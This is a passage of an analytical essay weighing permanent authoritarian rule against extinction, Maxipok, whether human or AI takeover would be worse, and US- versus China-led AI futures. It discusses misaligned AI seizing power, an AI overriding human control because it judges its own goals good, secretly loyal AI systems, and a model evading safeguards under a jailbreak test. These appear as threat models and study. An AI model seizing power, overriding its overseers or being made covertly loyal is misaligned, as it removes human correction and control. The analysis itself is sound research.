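A state that wanted permanent control would probably claim to be preventing something worse. It might promise to stop terrorists from killing everyone with engineered diseases, or to stop a misaligned AI from taking over. Even a regime that scores 0.01 could be worth accepting if the alternative were bad enough and likely enough.

### Different views of extinction

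Suppose extinction would kill everyone alive today, while the example regime would treat them well. On the total view, the regime is better than extinction if the good in its future outweighs the bad. The good outweighs the bad if the digital workers' lives are neutral, but not if each is slightly bad, with a value of −0.02 compared with 1 for a human subject's life.

People disagree about whether digital minds would more likely be happy or suffer. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of a week-long online debate about extinction, Dylan Richardson argued that digital minds built to be useful would probably enjoy being useful. A commenter called JackM replied that farmed animals are the closest comparison we have, and they suffer because of how people use them, although nobody wants them to. Richardson answered that farmed animals are poorly suited to farms, whereas engineers could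 design a digital worker for its job. But makers who don't understand consciousness might not know whether their workers were happy. Richardson still thought suffering was at least half as likely as happiness, which leaves the total view's ranking very uncertain.

Other people average wellbeing over everyone who ever lives instead of adding it up. As David Mathers noted in the same thread, new people then improve the world only if they are better off than the average person before them. If the workers' lives are neutral, the example regime's population averages 0.01 of a good life. If people so far have averaged more than that, averaging implies that extinction is better, even though nobody under the regime has a bad life. That is a strange reason to prefer extinction, and it counts against averaging at least as much as against the regime.

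On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Sudden extinction would still be terrible, because it would kill eight billion people. But a participant called Tax Geek, who holds such a view, wouldn't consider it a great moral catastrophe if humanity died out because people had fewer children. On this view, the example regime is better than sudden extinction, but it has no such advantage over a gradual extinction that harms nobody.

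Many people who think creating a happy person isn't good still believe that creating a miserable one is bad. Suppose extinction deprives eight billion people of half a lifetime each, or four billion lifetimes in all. If the regime eventually has 10³¹ subjects, and one in 10²¹ has a life as bad as an ordinary life is good, there will be ten billion bad lives. Extinction would then be better than the regime, however happy everyone else is. A free civilization of the same size would very likely have at least as many bad lives, so it would be worse than extinction too.

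Mathers asked why creating a happy person can't be good if creating a miserable one can be bad. Tax Geek replied that creating someone and making them happy are separate acts, and only making them happy is good. Someone who has a child and abandons it hasn't improved the world, even if a good family adopts the child. This explains why merely creating people might be neutral, but not why a ruler who creates people and also gives them excellent lives hasn't made the future better.

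Negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, so they don't consider extinction bad in itself. Strictly applied, their view ranks extinction above any regime that contains even minor suffering. But JoA, a participant who leans towards this view, pointed out that wild animals might go on suffering for millions of years after humanity had gone. An orderly regime might also contain less suffering than a free society, so a negative utilitarian might choose the regime over pluralism if extinction weren't an option.

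Some people want humanity to survive whatever the future's total value. One participant would prefer a bad human society to none. For people with this view, the example regime is clearly better than extinction, but they have to decide what counts as humanity. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi mention an AI that disempowers people but conserves the species, much as people have done with giant pandas. Our species would survive in that future but would lose most of what people hope will survive with it, such as their culture or the power to choose what happens next. A regime that redesigned its subjects to love its doctrine might also fail to preserve what people who want humanity to survive care about.

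| What someone cares about | Workers' lives are neutral | Workers' lives are worth −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | Regime is better | Extinction is better |
| Average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives | Depends on how good past lives were | Extinction is better if past lives were good on average |
| People alive today | Regime is better | Regime is better |
| People alive today, and not creating bad lives | Regime is better if almost no one's life is bad | Extinction is better |
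| Only suffering | Extinction is better if anyone suffers | Extinction is better |
| Humanity's survival | Regime is better | Regime is better |

### If neither is final

Extinction is final for humanity, but a regime might fall even if it intends to last forever. This can make survival worth choosing even when the regime itself scores below 0. For example, one regime scored −0.09 because it spent 1% of its resources on punishment. If its successor would score 0.5 after an early fall, and the chance of an early fall is *p*, the expected score is 0.5*p* − 0.09(1 − *p*), which is above 0 whenever *p* is more than about 15%.

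The calculation works only if the rulers eventually lose power and their successor is better. Nobody could be sure in advance that the rulers' hold on power was permanent, so anyone deciding whether humanity should survive under a cruel government would have to allow for some chance that the government would end.

The other complication favours extinction in this comparison. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill distinguished the extinction of humans from the extinction of all intelligent life that began on Earth. After humans died out, AI systems might build a civilization of their own, or another species might evolve high intelligence (his example was "Gorilla sapiens").

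The value scale sets extinction at 0, which assumes that nobody else would make good use of the stars humanity left behind. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of another civilization doing so, and that it would score 0.2. Extinction is then worth 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01, the same as the example regime. A long delay would reduce this value only slightly. If the universe's expansion carries about four galaxies out of reach each year, waiting 100 million years for a successor species would lose about 2% of the 20 billion now reachable.

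A permanent regime could prevent any such successor. It would govern the Earth, where another species might have evolved, and its machines would defend star systems that aliens might otherwise have settled. But the 5% may be far too high, since only one lineage in billions of years of life on Earth has produced a technologically advanced civilization. JoA also thought it an open question whether aliens would have better or worse values than ours. If they were cruel, a regime that kept them out would do some good.

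### Avoiding catastrophe at any price

Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb for choices like these, which he calls Maxipok. Under it, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any future that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule sorts futures into only two groups, so how it ranks a permanent regime depends on whether the regime counts as an existential catastrophe. If it doesn't, the rule treats it as no worse than the best possible future.

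Dichotomy is MacAskill and Assadi's name for the idea that, whatever we do, nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. If that is right, it makes sense to ignore the futures in between, and the only way to make a large difference is to move the future from the bad group to the good one.

One argument for Dichotomy is that perhaps any reasonably decent society that survives will keep correcting its mistakes until it is close to ideal. Bostrom has suggested that many good enough civilizations would end up on "the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi again offer the permanent world dictator as a counterexample, because no outside pressure would push such a ruler towards one result.

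Another argument assumes that value has a ceiling so low that a happy civilization around one star comes close to it. Almost any decent future would then come close too. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit, because making a world of agony ten times larger seems to make it many times worse. Filling all 10²² reachable star systems with agony would be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy civilization would be good, so even a one in 10²² chance of it would make humanity's survival bad on average. Someone who held this view would have little reason to follow Maxipok and some reason to hope for extinction.

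Agony on that scale is very unlikely if people with terrible lives would end them. That is more plausible in a free society than under a permanent regime, which could forbid suicide or build workers incapable of it.

Finally, the best use of resources might be so much better than the rest that any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. They ask whether it could be more than a thousand times as good as other likely uses of the same resources.

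Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience possible for any mind followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so if you would take the ten good years, you don't seem to believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than your own best. Research on perception suggests the same, since people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows much more slowly than the physical stimulus. But this evidence comes from brains that evolved to survive, and other minds might be capable of far greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi stay neutral on this question.

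Even if valorium exists, the universe might be divided between groups that produce it and groups that don't. The future's score would then roughly equal the share of galaxies the producers control. Raising that share from 10% to 11% would raise the score from about 0.1 to 0.11, a small improvement that doesn't involve preventing a catastrophe.

### A world government that prevents extinction

MacAskill and Assadi also give a case in which they think Maxipok leads to the wrong choice. In this case, small terrorist groups can make diseases capable of killing everyone, and there is a 1% chance that one will do so this century. A strong world government would cut that chance to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase the state's control over its citizens, which would lower the value of civilization by 5% at every future time. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*,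 a short version of the essay, describes choosing this government as saving the world in a way that makes it worse.

The calculation splits the effect of any choice into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do. Write *b* for carrying on as before and *x* for the new policy. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the change in expected value is

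(*Pₓ* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *Pₓ*(*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The left-hand part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the right-hand part is the change in what survival is worth. If the future without the world government is worth *K*, the gain is (1 − 0.99)*K*, or 0.01*K*. The loss is 1 × (*K* − 0.95*K*), or 0.05*K*. Forming the government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4%, even though it eliminates the risk from the terrorists.

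The government would break even if it reduced the future's value by 1%, the same as the extinction risk it removed. A state that removed a 10% risk could reduce that value by up to 10% and still break even. The example regime does very badly by this standard. If humanity would otherwise have a future worth 0.5, accepting a regime worth 0.01 makes sense on a linear view only if the chance of extinction without it is above 98%. If that future were worth only 0.05, the threshold would still be 80%.

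The 5% loss in MacAskill and Assadi's case also depends on the government lasting. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that its control becomes permanent, and that otherwise it ends soon enough to do negligible long-run harm. The expected loss is then 20% of 5%, or 1%, which equals the government's expected benefit. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties include clauses requiring governments to renew them. A world government founded on such a treaty would be less likely to become permanent.

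But the case counts only one century of risk. If the terrorists posed the same danger every century, humanity would have about a 5.9% chance of dying out within six centuries. A government that could keep the risk at zero for that long would be worth a 5% loss, unless better vaccines or detectors could eliminate the risk without it.

Some critics reply that 5% is an unusual figure, and that most possible lock-ins that would lead us away from the best futures would eliminate more than 90% of the value. A loss that large would itself be an existential catastrophe. Anyone following Maxipok would then reject the world government, since it would replace a 1% chance of catastrophe with near certainty. These critics add that a rule of thumb should be judged by how well it works in practice. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would kill everyone, but they are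 much less likely to agree on which values humanity should keep.

The reply fits the example regime well on a linear view, because the regime loses 98% of the value of a future worth 0.5. It is weaker on a view with a low ceiling, where the same regime might lose hardly any value. Counting severe lock-ins as catastrophes creates another problem for Maxipok. The term "catastrophe" then covers extinction as well as futures better and worse than extinction, and Maxipok gives no reason to prefer one catastrophe to another, even though people would want guidance on choosing between a bad regime and extinction.

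Another defence of Maxipok is that only extinction has lasting effects. The prospect of a permanent lock-in already counts against this claim. MacAskill and Assadi add that the claim would support a narrower rule than Maxipok, one that only requires some civilization descended from ours to survive. An AI civilization that had killed every human would satisfy this narrower rule, so people who adopted it would lose their main reason to work on AI alignment.

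### What a forum of altruists thought

The EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good, polled its readers on a related question from 17 to 23 March 2025. It asked how far they agreed that extra effort should go into making extinction less likely rather than into improving the futures in which we survive, where "we" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth.

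About 55 of the roughly 85 people whose votes appeared beside their comments leaned towards improving the future, and about 30 leaned towards preventing extinction. Commenters aren't a random sample of voters. Many of them voted close to the middle, and several changed their minds during the week. Participants were judging where one more person or dollar would do the most good, not ranking outcomes.

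Supporters of work on preventing extinction mostly argued that it was more practical. Buck thought that improving good futures probably mattered more but was much harder. NickLaing said he might change his mind if someone could name a project from 20 years ago that had aimed to improve the distant future and still mattered today. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, worried that ideals he would have accepted a century ago would look bad now, so he was reluctant to shape the future beyond making sure there was one. His worry is also a good argument against ideological lock-in, because later people could not correct a permanent doctrine.

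Many on the other side thought extinction too unlikely to deserve most of the attention. Fin Moorhouse put the chance of losing all intelligent life this century far below 1%, partly because AI systems would count as survivors. Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction at over 50% within five years unless people stopped developing superintelligent AI, and he didn't think an AI that wiped us out would matter morally. Two people with beliefs that far apart could vote differently even if they agreed about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be.

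Derek Shiller argued that almost everyone has a reason to fear extinction, but few people are working out how to reach a future worth having. OllieBase objected that every political movement thinks it is working toward such a future. Ozzie Gooen saw a danger in this work because if utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe, everyone else has 5% less. Such a contest could make a permanent takeover more tempting to each side.

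On the EA Forum's debate page, one person also objected to holding the debate at all, arguing that few projects clearly belong on one side or the other and that publicly weighing extinction against other harms might alienate people whose help the movement needs. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is a good example of the overlap. A state trying to seize the world might start a war that killed everyone, so stopping it could reduce the risk of extinction and improve the future if we survive.

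### Whether an AI would be a worse ruler

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a future under an AI that had seized power would be less bad than one under a person who had. Many people assume instead that a human dictator, however bad, would be better than a misaligned AI.

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems develop their characters. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty when they were advantageous, and people can still get ahead by behaving badly when nobody is watching. Companies, by contrast, deliberately train their models to be helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor a model's behaviour far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's. He thought the models of early 2025 were already much nicer, more patient and less selfish than most people.

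But the comparison should be between the kind of person and the kind of AI that would take over the world, because an average person or AI would not. If an AI has taken over, its makers' attempts to give it good values probably went wrong somewhere, and a person who has taken over is probably more ruthless than most.

This selection matters more for whichever group varies more. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores for better values. People average 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, because we know much less about how they will turn out. Suppose also that each group's scores follow a bell curve, and that any person or AI system scoring below 30 will seize power if they can. About 16% of each group scores below 30. Among them, the people average about 25 and the AI systems only about 14, even though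 AI systems as a whole have the higher average.

Davidson considers this picture but argues that it draws the distinction in the wrong place. People refrain from seizing power mostly because they respect the law, other people's freedom and other people's right to correct them. An AI could lack that respect and still want good things for the world. Its training to accept human control might have failed for reasons that didn't affect its training to be kind. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

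The same invented marks illustrate how much the comparison depends on the link between cooperativeness and good values. Suppose the least cooperative 16% of each group seize power, and the correlation between the two traits is 0.8 in people but only 0.3 in AI systems.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark of the whole group | 40 | 60 |
| Average of those who seize power, if bad values are the cause | 25 | 14 |
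| Average of those who seize power, if uncooperativeness is the cause | 28 | 46 |

If the correlation in AI systems were above about 0.7, human rulers would again be better than misaligned AI rulers. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on a correlation that nobody has measured in AI systems capable of taking over the world.

Davidson gives two further reasons to fear a human ruler. People can be vengeful or sadistic, whereas an AI probably wouldn't be unless its training had rewarded those traits. A human ruler might also make enormous mistakes with threats or dangerous technologies, though one who listened to a superintelligent adviser could avoid most of them. In the human ruler's favour, he notes that ambitious people often hurt others to get ahead, and someone who already owned everything would have less reason to.

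### Replies to Davidson

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several readers disputed the claim that AI systems would have goals that people could recognize as good. One pointed out that systems trained by trial and error often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, a system meant to recognize tumours may instead learn to recognize the rulers that doctors place beside them in photographs. A more capable system might learn something equally irrelevant that nobody could describe.

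Another reader thought Davidson would be right if companies kept training models mainly to imitate people and be pleasant, but expected companies to rely increasingly on rewarding models for completing tasks, which could produce much worse values. Davidson shares this worry. A system trained mostly on automated tasks might come to want well-organized code, or to dislike clocks that implied it was behind schedule, and a universe devoted to such things could be close to worthless. He still expects some kindness from the rest of its training to survive.

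Readers also disagreed about whether a human or an AI ruler would be more likely to kill everyone. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction by pursuing them. Another replied that no person has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler, for example, needed other people to run his state and fight his wars. The same reader suggested that if Hitler could have replaced anyone he chose with obedient machines, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

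The first reader answered that most of what people want, once they are fed and safe, involves other people, and that even a tyrant wants real subjects to love or fear him. The other reader doubted that this would protect anyone, because AI companions could be funnier, braver and more attractive than humans. This worry is serious for a purely selfish ruler. It is less serious for a regime whose doctrine is about saving or improving human beings, though a doctrine might also call for replacing them with more obedient believers.

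As one reader noted, people may need a narrower comparison than the one between a typical AI and a typical dictator, because alignment work makes the most difference when success and failure are close. An AI that its makers only just failed to align would probably keep more human values than one chosen at random, so the future it ruled might be better than the one usually pictured, in which a machine turns everything into paperclips.

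### How far to trust the models' kindness

Davidson's premise that models are kinder than people rests on how the models of early 2025 behaved. One reader in the LessWrong discussion guessed that in simulated scenarios Anthropic's model Claude was probably more altruistic and cooperative than the typical Western person, and that most other models were about the same as people or slightly worse. But the reader added that the models had nothing at stake, because they couldn't earn or lose money and would have had no use for it.

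Another reader asked Claude whether a more powerful version of itself would be willing to serve as a guardian of humanity within a world government. Claude answered that it would be extremely hesitant to take power, would want checks on its actions, and would work towards handing it back. This is encouraging, but a human politician might well say the same before taking office.

One of Davidson's critics said that people sound nicer than they act, and expected AI systems to do the same once they faced similar incentives. The critic also doubted that anyone could detect selfishness in an AI far cleverer than its supervisors. A reply in the same discussion was that a company has strong reasons to prevent bad behaviour, because one model's conduct reflects on millions of copies. The company can also record what a model thinks and does, and might use trusted systems of about human ability to help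 supervise more capable ones.

However, a company's reputation would no longer restrain an AI that had already taken control. Ruling the universe would also be extremely unfamiliar to the AI, so its good behaviour in conversations and simulated games is only weak evidence of how it would use that power.

### A state instead of a single usurper

Davidson compares an AI with one person or a small group who decide to seize control of the world. The example regime is a state whose officials may have inherited their power rather than taken it. They needn't be unusually ruthless, so the selection for ruthlessness is weaker. One LessWrong reader wasn't confident that US government control of the world would be good either, even with AI that followed instructions.

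A regime that believed in eternal punishment for heretics might score far below 0, whereas a misaligned AI that cared only about some meaningless pattern would have no reason to punish them. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, the AI would then be the safer ruler. But the AI might also create huge numbers of digital workers and neglect them, as the example regime does.

On a linear view, an AI would need to create very little value to do better than the example regime. Suppose training left an AI with a weak concern for others, so that it used 2% of the universe's resources for excellent lives and the rest for things with no value. It would score 0.02, twice as much as the regime. But people alive today could easily fare better under the regime, which would keep them prosperous, whereas the AI might kill them and use its 2% to create new minds. A person-affecting view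 would then favour the regime, and so would the wish for humanity to survive.

A government might still argue that it had to take control of the world because a misaligned AI would otherwise do so. If the AI's future would be worth nothing and a free future 0.5, then on a linear view accepting the example regime makes sense only if the chance of an AI takeover is above 98%, the same threshold as for extinction. If the AI's future would be worth 0.02, no level of risk would justify accepting the regime. The government's case would be much stronger if it offered to prevent the takeover and then give up its power.

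## Comparison with a future led by liberal states

In practice, people usually ask whether it would be worse for the Chinese Communist Party or the United States to lead in advanced AI, since the leader might end up controlling the long-term future. This compares two existing governments rather than the example regime and a free future worth 0.5, which nobody can simply choose.

OscarD expects people in a Chinese-led future to live fairly well, but thinks such a future would miss most of the possible value because its rulers would be worse at finding and adopting better values. He is fairly confident that a US-led future would be better by his own standards, though very unsure how much better. He also admits that he has more American than Chinese friends and no particular expertise on China.

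### Where better values come from

OscarD's main argument is about moral innovation. In recent centuries, many societies have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future people. His impression is that most of these changes began in the West and reached China and other authoritarian states later, if at all. He mentions the Soviet Union as a partial exception, since it had more women in paid work than Western countries did, and had them earlier.

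He also thinks moral philosophy is much stronger in the West. When a reader asked for evidence, he said he hears about cutting-edge science from China far more often than cutting-edge philosophy, and that what he hears has a strong Western slant. This is too little evidence to support the claim. Another reader pointed to Mohism, a Chinese school that judged actions by how much they benefited everyone, more than two thousand years before utilitarianism.

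The historical claim is more useful, even if it is only roughly right. If China has imported many of its new moral ideas, a Chinese world government would lose that source because no foreign countries would remain, but an American world government would have no foreign critics either.

A state's concern for animals matters mainly as evidence of how it would treat digital minds. OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, but he notes that the United States has awful factory farms too. He also suggests that kindness to animals may increase with wealth, in which case China could catch up. In a LessWrong discussion, one reader claimed that China has practically no concept of animal welfare. Another replied that Buddhists have long regarded animals as sentient, and that 14% of Chinese people are vegetarian compared with 4% of Americans. The first reader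 found a figure of only 5% for China and thought the country's lower meat consumption might reflect lower incomes.

The records of China and the United States don't suggest that either would notice the suffering of digital workers if their labour were profitable. The United States may have a small advantage because its campaigners can organize and publish more freely. But one of OscarD's readers thought China might switch to meat substitutes sooner if they became cheaper, since Americans may treat them as a political issue.

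Private donations reveal little about how a state would use distant galaxies, and OscarD rightly puts little weight on them. China came last among 24 major countries for charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP, while the United States gave 1.44%, or 48 times as much. But a reader explained that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do work that charities do elsewhere, and that scandals involving the Red Cross have made people wary of donating. The Nordic countries also rank fairly low for giving, yet Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the world's highest scores for liberal democracy in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

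OscarD's best evidence is Taiwan, which shares much of China's cultural heritage but became a democracy. He rates it much higher than China for pluralism and for moral and institutional innovation. This suggests that the Party's system of government, rather than Chinese culture, causes most of the problem he describes. Taiwan is only one case, a small island with its own history and a powerful protector, so it can't prove this, but it does make explanations based on "Chinese values" much less convincing.

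Taiwan's example also weakens the case for trusting the United States. If institutions matter more than culture, American traditions won't protect the future once American institutions have failed.

### Whether the United States would stay liberal

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked why so many people assume advanced AI would be better in the hands of the US government than the CCP. He is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each.

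Erich Grunewald replied that the United States has more checks and balances, including voters, courts, a free press and independent nonprofits, which might stop somebody from using early AI to seize power. He also thought the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in China. Jackson Wagner added that Americans can change their government every four years, so they might get a few chances to change direction before anyone could make a settlement permanent.

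A reader called sanyer doubted that these checks would survive, because whichever group controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and Congress. Another reader, mako yass, thought a conspiracy unlikely, because it would need many AI researchers to commit an obvious crime together and trust one another not to reveal it. He found it easier to imagine a lone chief executive giving himself a secret way to take control. sanyer answered that the researchers might be AI systems, which the executive could order to make every later system secretly loyal to him.

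Democracy could end in a liberal state without a coup. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. A small group with a vast AI workforce might get around them while elections went on as usual. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Wilbin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" because, as that paper argues, states used to need their citizens. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, though that estimate covers more than the end of democracy.

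80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats the danger as serious for a similar reason. But it also lists counterarguments, including that power might stay widely distributed by default and that the future might turn out all right even if power becomes concentrated.

American democracy has also weakened recently. Nord and colleagues of the V-Dem project score countries from 0 to 1 using the judgements of thousands of scholars and other experts. The US score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about its level in 1965, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place in a single year. For the first time in over 50 years, they do not class the US as a liberal democracy, mainly because Congress did much less to restrain the president. They still class it as a democracy and rated the 2024 elections free and fair. China is among the lowest-scoring countries. Expert ratings can reflect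 the experts' own politics, but even if these ratings exaggerate the American decline, the gap with China remains very large.

Nord and colleagues also found that 28 of the 44 countries now becoming more autocratic were democracies when their decline began, and that democracy has already broken down in 15 of those 28 (54%). This share isn't the chance that American democracy will fail, because the list leaves out countries such as Brazil and Poland, which reversed their decline before democracy broke down. On the other hand, eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only in the past two years, so some of them may still fail.

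More importantly, these countries could recover because nobody had the technology to prevent it. With advanced AI, one bad government might be able to prevent recovery permanently. If a pluralist society had a 1% chance each year of falling under permanent control, it would have about a 37% chance of remaining pluralist for a century. Like a dictatorship, it would last only if its yearly chance of ending kept falling.

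### Other ways a US-led future could go wrong

One of OscarD's readers pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West than in China, which is a good reason not to assume that liberal countries have only liberal values. But in the survey on hell discussed earlier, some participants from both countries consistently wanted to create one, somewhat more of them Chinese than American. Which country has more such people matters less than whether a few of them could act on their wishes without anyone else's consent.

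The same reader worried that groups in the West might use AI to become self-sufficient, then settle space under their own rules. If every group could leave, some might torture digital minds where nobody could intervene, which would be a failure of pluralism rather than a return to dictatorship. Another reader expected American futures to vary more than Chinese ones, which would make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

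American leaders might also be more eager than Chinese leaders to rule everyone. In the discussion under Tomás B.'s post, a reader, Ben, imagined a Chinese AI that thought Confucianism was right for China and let foreigners keep their inferior philosophies as long as they posed no threat, while an American AI might think democracy was right for everyone and feel obliged to spread it. Ben preferred the American ideals but thought they made world domination by a single power more likely. His comparison may be too generous to China's government, since Marxism is also meant to apply to everyone. Still, if a Chinese-led future left half the galaxies to other people and an American-led one left them none, the Chinese-led future could be much better.

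Other readers thought the Communist Party might share the wealth from AI more evenly. In their view, American companies and billionaires could keep most of it while everyone else lived on a basic income that the owners could withdraw. China's government has restrained its billionaires before, and one of Xi Jinping's stated goals is "common prosperity".

But as Jackson Wagner noted in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Xi also opposes what he calls "welfarism". During downturns, his government has preferred investing in strategic industries to giving households more to spend. Wagner thought American politics might shift quickly, perhaps towards some form of socialism under another name, if AI took most people's jobs. OscarD worried that either state might neglect people who were no longer useful to it, but he would be more surprised if the United States let its own people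 become very poor.

The long-run value of the future depends partly on what the state shares. An equal income could make everyone alive today comfortable while the government decided how to use every other star system. If the state gave each citizen a permanent share of those systems, people with different values could use them differently or trade them. A communist party that did this would create a more pluralist future than a democracy that let five companies own the galaxies. But the party would have to give up the control over resources that it has always tried to keep.

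Some people doubt that the choice of country matters much. Mitchell Porter suggested in the LessWrong discussion that the differences between human political systems might look trivial beside the power of a superintelligence, since nobody designed any of them to include one. He thought that accidents of culture and individual psychology could matter more. Another reader, robo, noted that people vary more within countries than between them, but that individual differences tend to average out in a large bureaucracy. He thought 100 Americans writing an AI's constitution would probably give more weight to political self-determination than 100 Chinese people would.

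### The chance of getting there

Even if a US-led future would be better than a Chinese-led one, trying to secure it could make both less likely by raising the risk that a war or a misaligned AI destroys civilization first.

In June 2026, a LessWrong writer argued that the Chinese Communist Party might be more willing to slow down AI development, because a party obsessed with keeping power has a strong reason to fear AI that could take it away. China had turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after the United States allowed their sale, and its government had publicized court rulings that protected workers from replacement by AI. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

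This is weak evidence of caution about superintelligence. China may have refused the chips to protect its own chip industry, and the court rulings protect jobs. A government that fears a rogue AI can also fail to hear about one, because officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors. The writer gave Chernobyl as an example, and concluded that China probably wouldn't win the race, but that the outcome might not be much worse if it did.

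Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, takes the opposite view. Its *2028* (2026) argues that democracies should tighten controls on chip exports to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a test by a US government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors. The test measured how easily people could misuse the model, not whether it would escape human control.

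Chinese researchers do work on these dangers. A 2024 Concordia AI survey cited by Porter counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems. OscarD still expects a Chinese lead to mean less effort to prevent an AI takeover. He adds that, because the United States is currently ahead, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. A country a year ahead could stop for three months to work on safety without losing its lead, but a country one month ahead probably couldn't. Anthropic likewise warns that in a close race, companies may skip precautions and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind.

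A large lead would help only if the leader used some of it to improve safety, and OscarD isn't sure that the United States would. Trying to build one could also provoke the race it was supposed to prevent, because a government that expected its rival to gain permanent control might speed up or even start a war. OscarD thinks the effect on the risk of war is very hard to predict. A country far behind might accept that it had lost, or it might become desperate. One of his readers wanted people to take seriously the possibility that China's government is worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies, but that raising tensions to stop it from winning would still do more harm than good.

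Governments can try to reduce that tension without agreeing on values. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the two presidents had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News (2026). The talks are far from a joint limit on development, but they show that both governments see some of the same dangers.

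Grunewald also doubted that anyone faces a choice between AI in America and AI in China. A more realistic choice might be whether China reaches a given level of AI capability 6 to 12 months after the United States or only 3 to 6 months after. If neither country could then overpower the other, the world might have two centres of power, even if neither was liberal at home.

### How the gap shrinks

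Let *p* be the chance that a US-led future stays pluralist. Suppose that, on a linear view, a pluralist future is worth 0.5 and a future in which a few people take permanent control of the United States is worth 0.01, the same as under the example regime. The expected score of a US-led future is then 0.5*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*).

Suppose also that a Chinese-led future has a 10% chance of becoming pluralist, as Taiwan did, and is otherwise worth 0.01. Its expected score is 0.059. The difference between the two futures' expected scores is 0.49(*p* − 0.1), which falls steadily as *p* falls and reaches zero when *p* is 10%.

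The last column of the table accounts for the risks of racing. Suppose that without a race, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe (extinction or a worthless AI takeover), and that the United States has a 70% chance of leading if humanity does avoid it. Racing raises that 70% to 90% but makes catastrophe more likely. The column shows how low the chance of avoiding catastrophe can fall before racing does more harm than good.

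| Chance that a US-led future stays pluralist | Score of a US-led future | Advantage over a Chinese-led future | Racing does more harm than good if the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.451 | 0.392 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.255 | 0.196 | 67% |
| 20% | 0.108 | 0.049 | 72% |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0 | 80% |

All these probabilities are invented, and people disagree widely about the true values. One forum commenter put the chance of extreme power concentration, loss of democracy or something similar at about 40%. If a US-led future had that chance of failing, *p* would be 60% and the advantage would be 0.245.

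A race could also reduce *p*. A government that treated AI as a wartime project might take over the leading companies, keep their work secret and give the president emergency powers over it. If this lowered *p* from 50% to 40%, the expected score of racing would be 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.206 + 0.1 × 0.059), or about 0.153, even if the race added no risk of catastrophe. Without the race, it would be 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.255 + 0.3 × 0.059), or about 0.157. The ten-point fall in the chance of staying pluralist would more than cancel the benefit of raising the chance of winning from 70% to 90%.

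The table is based on the assumption that permanent rule by a few Americans would be exactly as bad as permanent rule by the Communist Party. If the American rulers instead resembled the punishing regime that scored −0.09, a US-led future would need about a 25% chance of staying pluralist, rather than 10%, to be as good as the Chinese-led one. Making the same change to the Chinese rulers would favour the United States.

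The comparison depends just as much on the value assigned to the pluralist future. If that value were 0.05, closer to MacAskill's estimate for the future in general, every advantage in the table would be about a twelfth as large.

On a bounded view with joint counting, even the example regime scores near 1, so it hardly matters which country leads. Racing would then be a mistake if it made catastrophe even slightly more likely.
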